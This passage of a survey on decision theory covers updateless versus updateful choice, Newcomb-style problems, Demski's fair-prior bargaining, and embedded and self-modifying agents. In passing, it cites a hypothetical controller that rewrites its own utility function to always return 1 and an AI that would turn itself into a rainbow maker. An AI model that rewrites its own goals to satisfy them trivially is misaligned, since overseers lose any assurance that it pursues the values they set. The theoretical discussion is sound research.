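Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updateful agent would do and makes whatever people value. Otherwise, it picks the Nash bargaining solution, which is the policy with the highest product of the two parties' gains over this fallback. In this example, any policy that is better than the fallback for one party is worse for the other, so the AI makes what people value. In other cases both parties could gain, such as when each universe is better suited to producing what people value in the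 other.

The result is still the best policy under some prior. Here that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19, which makes all four policies equally good. Demski calls it a fair prior, as opposed to the honest 50–50 one. To remain stable, the AI must also use the fair prior to judge rewrites, because under the honest prior it would gain 5 by turning itself into a rainbow maker.

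A reader objected that if people care equally about both universes, there is no point in finding out which one they are in, and the AI should just make rainbows. Demski answered that this is right if "half puppies, half rainbows" best describes what people want. It is wrong if people have definite values but are unsure what they are, because the AI could then serve those values, whichever they turn out to be. The 50% figure is the same in both cases, so the choice of policy depends on whether it is part of people's preferences or a belief about what those preferences are.

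The method also has a technical weakness. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero even if every other hypothesis would benefit. Demski suggests that some new rule might allow a policy that benefits a large enough coalition of hypotheses, even if it doesn't benefit the rest.

### Choosing later values from an earlier standpoint

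In most versions of updateless decision theory, the agent returns to its earlier beliefs but keeps its present utility function. This is odd if it goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is, since it is hard to see how it would still know what it cares about.

One could instead let the earlier self choose both a policy and a procedure by which the later self will form its values from experience. If the earlier self wanted only to satisfy whatever values it ended up with, it would choose a procedure that led to easily satisfied values, much as the hedonistic controller gave itself a utility function that always returned 1. So to compare procedures, it also needs preferences about how its values should develop.

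Suppose an agent will come to value either paperclips or lollipops, with equal probability, in a world where one is ten times easier to make. If its values develop independently of which product is easier to make, it makes 10 units of what it values half the time and 1 unit the other half, for an average of 5.5. If it comes to value whichever is easier, it makes 10 every time. An earlier self that cares only about average output will choose the second process, but one that wants its values to come from careful reflection may accept a lower average.

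Having the earlier self fix a procedure for revising the agent's values seems to add nothing formal to the theory. The procedure's output is just another observation, like a sensor reading, and an ordinary policy can already say how to respond to it. But the agent's wants can now change as it learns, while its preferences about how they should change stay the same. The agent then chooses its policy before it has its later values, though the choice still depends on the values it holds at the time.

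## Whether to judge actions, policies or programs

Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal intelligence, divides theories of rational choice into three levels. Action theory is about choosing the best action, policy theory the best policy, and agent theory the best agent to build. The levels differ in how much of the agent the rest of the world can respond to.

| Level | What the theorist compares | What the world can respond to |
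|---|---|---|
| Action | Actions | What the agent does |
| Policy | Policies | Also what the agent would do in other situations |
| Agent | Programs and the machines that run them | Anything about the agent, including its code |

Wyeth regards action theory as a simplification of policy theory, and policy theory as a simplification of agent theory. Agent theory is the most realistic, because every real agent is a physical part of its world, but it has no general solution. Action theory leaves out the most and has been by far the most useful in practice. In *Coherent Care*, Demski treats the three theories as roughly three ways of looking at one subject, whereas Wyeth would prefer to treat them as separate fields. The disagreement matters when the theories imply different choices.

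### Seeing the large box empty

Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. In the version of this problem described earlier, the contents depended on what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. In a variant that Demski mentions, Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing it empty, and fills it if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these values:

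| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | Leave the small box | $990,990 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | $11,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $10,990 |

Now suppose the agent looks and the large box is empty. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the small box, which holds $1,000. The evidential decision theorist can already see that the large box is empty, so leaving the small one is no longer evidence that the large one is full. An updateless agent leaves the small box and gets nothing, because agents with this policy find the large box full 99% of the time.

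With these sums, leaving the small box when you see that the large one is empty is the better policy even if Omega is right only slightly more than half the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems with this structure are fairly common because the predictor doesn't need to be very accurate. Employers judge whether applicants are trustworthy and spouses judge whether their partners are faithful, and they often do much better than chance.

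### Two questions or one

Perhaps the two sides don't disagree. Leaving the small box is part of the best policy, and taking it is the best action for someone who already sees that the large box is empty. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacAskill says a causal decision theorist can hold that defecting is the right act but that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski reports a version of this view from Daniel Herrmann, who holds that updateless decision theory just applies the evidential standard to policies instead of actions. Wyeth holds a similar view.

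This reconciliation lets someone accept causal decision theory as an account of rational acts and still refuse to build AI systems that follow it. It also draws attention to when an agent chooses its policy. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objected to a thought experiment in which one person could "decide to follow FDT" (functional decision theory) while a causal decision theorist had no way to bind himself. Deciding to follow a theory is also an act, and a causal decision theorist may have good reason to do it if he can do so before the prediction is made.

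But the agent in front of the empty box still has to take the small box or leave it. If it has the best policy, it will leave the small box, which is a mistake under action theory. The reconciliation explains why the two recommendations differ but doesn't settle which one to follow.

### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski argues that the same test can apply to both theories. He starts with a decision-point, which is an agent's beliefs and values at one moment and the actions open to it. He thinks a decision problem must also specify how an agent comes to be in that position, whereas someone who thinks of decision theory as advice would treat the decision-point as the whole problem.

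He therefore defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions, and a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a record of what happened, along with how good it was. The problem can involve chance, and it can call the procedure on several decision-points, including ones that never really arise. It can't read the procedure's code. With a perfect Omega, the problem of the empty box has three steps:

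1. Call the procedure on "the large box is empty".
2. Fill the large box if the procedure leaves the small one. Otherwise, leave the large box empty.
3. Call the procedure on what the boxes really contain, and pay out.

An agent using a causal procedure takes the small box in the first step, finds the large box empty in the third, and gets $1,000. An agent using an updateless procedure leaves the small box in the first step, finds the large box full in the third, and gets $1,001,000. The same steps can be used for any other procedure.

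In the smoking lesion problem, suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion. But if everyone follows a causal procedure, everyone smokes, and only 50% of smokers have the lesion. The procedure therefore gets a false belief from the problem's statistics about what its own smoking indicates. Demski thinks it is unfair to misinform a procedure and then blame it for a bad choice.

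He gives two definitions of when a problem gives a procedure correct information. Under observation calibration, each call to the procedure comes with an observation, and the beliefs in the decision-point must match the true probabilities given that observation. Observations that never occur are exempt. The problem of the empty box passes this test because the procedure does find the large box empty if it takes the small one. If it doesn't take the small one, the observation occurs only in Omega's imagination, so it is exempt.

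Evidential decision theory has trouble with observation calibration because an action that the procedure never takes has a true probability of zero, and the theory can't evaluate actions with zero probability. One remedy Demski likes is to assume that the agent has a tiny chance of taking any action by mistake.

Subjective-state calibration is stricter about predictions. Whenever the procedure receives a given set of beliefs, even inside Omega's prediction, those beliefs must match how often they turn out to be true. The problem of the empty box now fails this test, because Omega makes the procedure certain that the large box is empty and may then fill it. For the problem to pass, Omega must instead give the procedure the belief that the large box appears empty, and the procedure must allow for the possibility that it is only part of a prediction.

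This changes what an updateful agent does. Suppose it would take the small box. Omega then calls it twice with this belief, once in the prediction and once for real, so it could reasonably give each a probability of one half. Leaving the small box gets the real agent $1,001,000 if this call is the prediction and nothing if it is the real one, an average of $500,500. Taking the small box gets the real agent $1,000 either way. An updateful agent that cares what the real agent receives will therefore leave the small box, even if it follows causal decision theory.

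Subjective-state calibration favours updateful agents because it ensures their current beliefs contain what they need to choose well, while observation calibration favours updateless agents because it lets a predictor imagine the agent seeing something that never happens. Demski leans towards observation calibration, which seems to cover more problems and doesn't require an opinion on how to count copies of an agent, the question people disagree about in the Sleeping Beauty problem. He also says he could be persuaded that the two conditions are equally general.

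If observation calibration is the right condition, and the best procedure is the one with the highest average score, then the same test applies to theories of action and theories of policy, and an updateless procedure scores highest. However, an updateless procedure needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply, so no single one is best for every problem. Evidential procedures need only the decision-point, while causal procedures also need information about causes.

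Causal decision theorists don't accept average winnings as the test of a rational act. The philosopher David Lewis also thought that people who are only partly rational, and who may not know how they choose, should be able to get advice from decision theory. Demski replies that a designer wouldn't introduce such a flaw on purpose. That is a good answer about design, but it doesn't help someone who needs advice much, and Herrmann could take it as more evidence that design and advice are separate questions.

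### Choices that work against each other

Demski's other argument doesn't depend on anyone designing the agent. In nature, an agent's parts and behaviours serve shared purposes. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide through the water. This is why Demski thinks good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other. On one definition, a procedure creates conflict if some other procedure would be better by the standards of at least one of the agent's decision-points and no worse by those of the rest.

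A problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows how such a conflict can arise. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the simplest case for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act you know leaves you worse off than an alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which causal decision theory can violate.

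Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time. The opaque box holds $100 if she expected the agent to take only that box, and the transparent box holds $10. After choosing but before opening either box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| The two choices | She expected one box | She expected both |
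|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, then bet that she was right | $110 − $75 = $35 | $10 + $25 = $35 |
| Take one box, then bet that she was wrong | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and then bets that the predictor was right, because that bet gains $5 on average. She ends up with $35 whatever the prediction was, although she knew from the start that taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong would have given her $75.

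She can reply that no single choice would have secured the $75. If she had taken one box, she would still have bet that the predictor was right and might have lost $75. Each choice was the best available, given what she expected to do next. This is the kind of advice Demski objects to, since both of her decisions serve the same desire for money and could have served it better.

The principle doesn't settle what an agent should do in front of the empty box. An agent that leaves the small box there ends up with less than it could have had, and only other possible versions of it gain. Demski allows an agent to care only about the world it turns out to be in, and such an agent may also refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. He connects this to *Geometric UDT*, where the outcome depends on which facts an agent treats as bearing on its values. If all facts do, the agent is fully updateful,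 and if none do, it is fully updateless. He says he hasn't worked out the details.

### Actions that may fail

Another reason to evaluate policies, unrelated to predictors, is that agents can't always do what they choose. Ordinary decision theory assumes they can, as Pollock (2002) points out in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*. Someone deciding between a film and a book should consider that a bus strike might stop her from reaching the cinema. The expected value of going to the film doesn't include this risk, because it assumes that she goes.

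Evaluating trying to go isn't enough, because people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn up in an incinerator can't try to paint it red. A decision also always comes at least slightly before the act, so nobody can be certain when deciding that they will still be able to try.

In Pollock's example, a person gets $10 whatever happens. Doing A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try it. Doing B would bring another $1, and she can certainly do it. A is clearly the better choice. Yet if we multiply the $20 she would have after A by the 50% chance, we get $10, which is less than the $11 she would have after B. The mistake is to discount the $10 that she gets anyway. Pollock's measure discounts only what the attempt adds:

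expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

where EV is expected value. For A this is ½ × ($20 − $10) = $5, and for B it is $1.

The last term is conditional on the agent being able to try A, because being able to try may itself be good news. For example, only someone who has won a $20 note can try rotating it in her hand, but rotating it adds nothing to the $20.

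Pollock proves that comparing actions by this measure is the same as comparing policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their expected value. Here those policies are worth $15 and $11. Similarly, a program that plans to patch its code at midnight may no longer have permission by then, but it can now adopt the policy of installing the patch if it can.

This supports evaluating policies, but it does not support updateless choice. Without predictors, a complete policy such as "try A if you can, and otherwise do B" never requires an act that looks worse once its condition is met. Pollock treats the problem as independent of the dispute that led to causal decision theory.

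### When the world responds to the policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter formalise agents whose world contains hidden information about them. This hidden state can affect both what an agent does and what it observes, so the agent's actions are evidence about the state. They find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from what has happened so far and the action it takes next. A policy-evidential agent also uses everything it would do later, including in situations it will probably never meet.

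Their example involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are infected. All of the infected people meet a kitten, and 40 pet it. Of the 50 healthy people, 25 meet a kitten and 5 pet it. Being ill has a utility of −10, petting a kitten has a utility of +1, and having a doctor cure the parasite in advance has a utility of −2. Both kinds of agent would refuse to pet a kitten, because petting it would be strong evidence of infection, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor.

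The action-evidential agent gives itself a 75% chance of meeting a kitten. Of the 30 people who meet one and don't pet it, 10 are infected, so it puts its chance of illness at 75% × 1/3 = 25%. Its expected loss without a doctor is 2.5, so it pays for the cure. The policy-evidential agent instead counts everyone whose behaviour fits the policy of never petting a kitten, including the 25 people who never meet one. Of these 55 people, 10 are infected. Its expected loss without a doctor is about 1.8, so it stays at home.

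Causal decision theory has only one natural extension, because a causal agent makes the same prediction about its next observation whether it considers one action or a whole policy. Setting a future action by intervention gives the agent no evidence about that observation.

Even the policy-evidential agent isn't updateless, because Everitt, Leike and Hutter require its policy to remain the best one at each choice. If it could look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, it would refuse, because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. If it saw that the opaque box was empty, it would take the other box, as the action-evidential and causal agents would.

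*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error in Newcomblike decision processes. These are Markov decision processes in which the next state and the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car drove carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others, careful driving might look clearly better. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it.

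In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy is to take one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box is therefore worth 10*p* on average, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

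Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one under every policy, but the best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10 on average.

Bell and colleagues study common learning methods in which an agent estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if the agent keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action the agent takes is the best one given that it has that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is always to take both boxes, so an agent that settles gets 5 instead of 10.

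Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there, and the agent scores 10 if it picks the other city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't follow that policy, so its policy keeps changing. Agents that vary their choices more smoothly did settle in a similar problem when they reduced the randomness slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues constructed another problem in which these agents almost surely never settle.

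Other researchers have shown that agents that estimate the value of policies directly settle on the best of the policies they consider. The level at which an agent assigns values can therefore determine whether it learns to take one box or two, even when the environment and rewards are the same. Bell and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear how practical it is to learn the values of policies.

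### An agent that predicts itself

An agent can treat itself as part of the world and still evaluate one action at a time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are complete universes, each of which predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent learns about which universe it is in both when it acts and when it observes something.

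Suppose the agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with a program that may be similar to it, and it considers four universes.

| Universe | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40% | 3 |
| Both defect | 40% | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 10% | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 10% | 5 |

To evaluate cooperating, the agent considers only the universes in which it cooperates. In those, the other program cooperates with a probability of 80%, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. By the same method, defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent would keep the probability that the other program cooperates at 50% for both options. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues say their agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in, even though each universe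 already determines what it will do.

The probabilities in this example favour universes where the programs act alike. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this assumption needn't be arbitrary, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore also favours similar agents.

The agent's predictions become accurate if its hypotheses include the universe it is in. This is hard to arrange because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses and their weights. Adding the correct hypothesis could therefore change the agent's behaviour and make the hypothesis wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some sets of hypotheses are rich enough to avoid this problem, but these sets rely on idealised predictors that no ordinary computer program could reproduce.

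They chose the action-evidential rule partly because it resembles how current AI models predict text and actions. They set aside functional and policy-evidential decision theory, which they considered hard to formalise in their setting. Their agent can therefore cooperate with its copies. But like Everitt, Leike and Hutter's evidential agents, it would take the small box once it saw that the large one was empty.

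### Programs that share a policy

Many programs can carry out the policy of following the greenhouse sensor. One looks up the answer in a two-line table, another recalculates the expected utilities after every reading, and a third passes the reading through a large neural network that happens to give the same two answers. The bed does equally well under all three, but the programs differ in how fast they answer, how much electricity they use, and how easily an engineer can prove that they will never open the valve after a "damp" reading. A rewrite might change only these properties, in which case a ranking of policies would rank the old and new programs equally.

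This can do more than leave ties unbroken. Suppose a predictor has one hour to read a program's code. A transparent box holds $1,000. She puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she can prove that the program will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

| Program | Its choice | Can she prove that it takes one box? | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single line that returns "one box" | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
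| A single line that returns "both boxes" | Both boxes | No | $1,000 |
| A million tangled lines that always return "one box" | One box | No | $0 |

Taking one box gives either the best or the worst result here, depending on which program uses that policy, so no ranking of the two policies can reproduce the order of the three programs. The tangled program could gain $1,000,000 by rewriting itself as a single line before the predictor starts reading, without changing any of its choices.

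A more detailed description of behaviour would capture differences in speed. If waiting another second counts as an action, a slow program and a fast one have different policies. Electricity use could also count as part of a program's output. But this doesn't capture differences in how readable the code is, because a one-line program and a million-line program could answer at the same moment and use the same amount of power.

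Another response is to exclude predictors like this one. Demski's decision problems can call a procedure but not read its code, and the tiling theorem for UDT1.1 assumes that an agent's expected utility doesn't depend on which language its designers used. Bell and colleagues give a practical reason for a similar restriction. Even someone with the source code may be unable to calculate the exact probabilities of a program's actions. She can estimate them by running the program many times, but she would then be responding only to the policy.

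A predictor can run a program to see what it chooses, provided the program finishes quickly. If the program takes a week to choose and the predictor has an hour, the predictor has to read the code or guess. Wyeth also finds it odd to assume that the world can see an agent's policy but not the program behind it. By contrast, much of the earlier research on cooperation between similar agents gave them access to each other's source code or decision algorithms, according to Meulemans and colleagues.

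A predictor might also respond to something more general than a program but more specific than a policy. *Notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a whole person, including her memories, from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her and may run in many more places. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reproduces only that algorithm. It could then treat two people with different memories as the same, but might still distinguish two programs that reach the same answers by different methods.

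Someone who wants to keep a single ranking as the basic fact about preferences could rank programs instead of policies. This would put the readable program above the tangled one. But it gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, which was the reason for reducing beliefs and values to a policy ranking.

### Building an agent inside its world

Ranking programs is still a simplification, because a program runs on a machine that is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list several ways this undermines the usual models. The agent can't treat the world as a function that takes its actions and returns results. Its model of the world has to fit inside the world. The agent also has to think about itself as a physical object whose parts can change and work against each other.

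The earliest formal attempt to measure the intelligence of such an agent is Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence. They start with an agent that shares its computer memory with the environment, then let the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. The environment can therefore modify the agent and impose the limits on memory and computing time described earlier. The measure combines Shane Legg's universal measure of intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which means being the best program for a particular machine.

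Because the environment runs the code, it can respond to how the code is written as well as to what the code does. The framework can therefore describe a predictor that rewards readable programs, which a Newcomblike decision process can't. But Wyeth doesn't know of any practical algorithm derived from the framework.

Fallenstein and Soares agree that this framework fits the real world better than the traditional one, but show that it creates new problems for agents that rewrite themselves. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever. Each version leaves the task to the next one because it can prove that some later version will do it.

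Wyeth doubts that agent theory will ever have a solution as general as the ones for simpler problems, because the best thing to build depends on the details of the world. It may not even be intelligent. If a flood is coming, it might be a boat. A boat makes no choices, so a designer can't compare it with a program by ranking their policies. The designer has to consider how the world would turn out with each.
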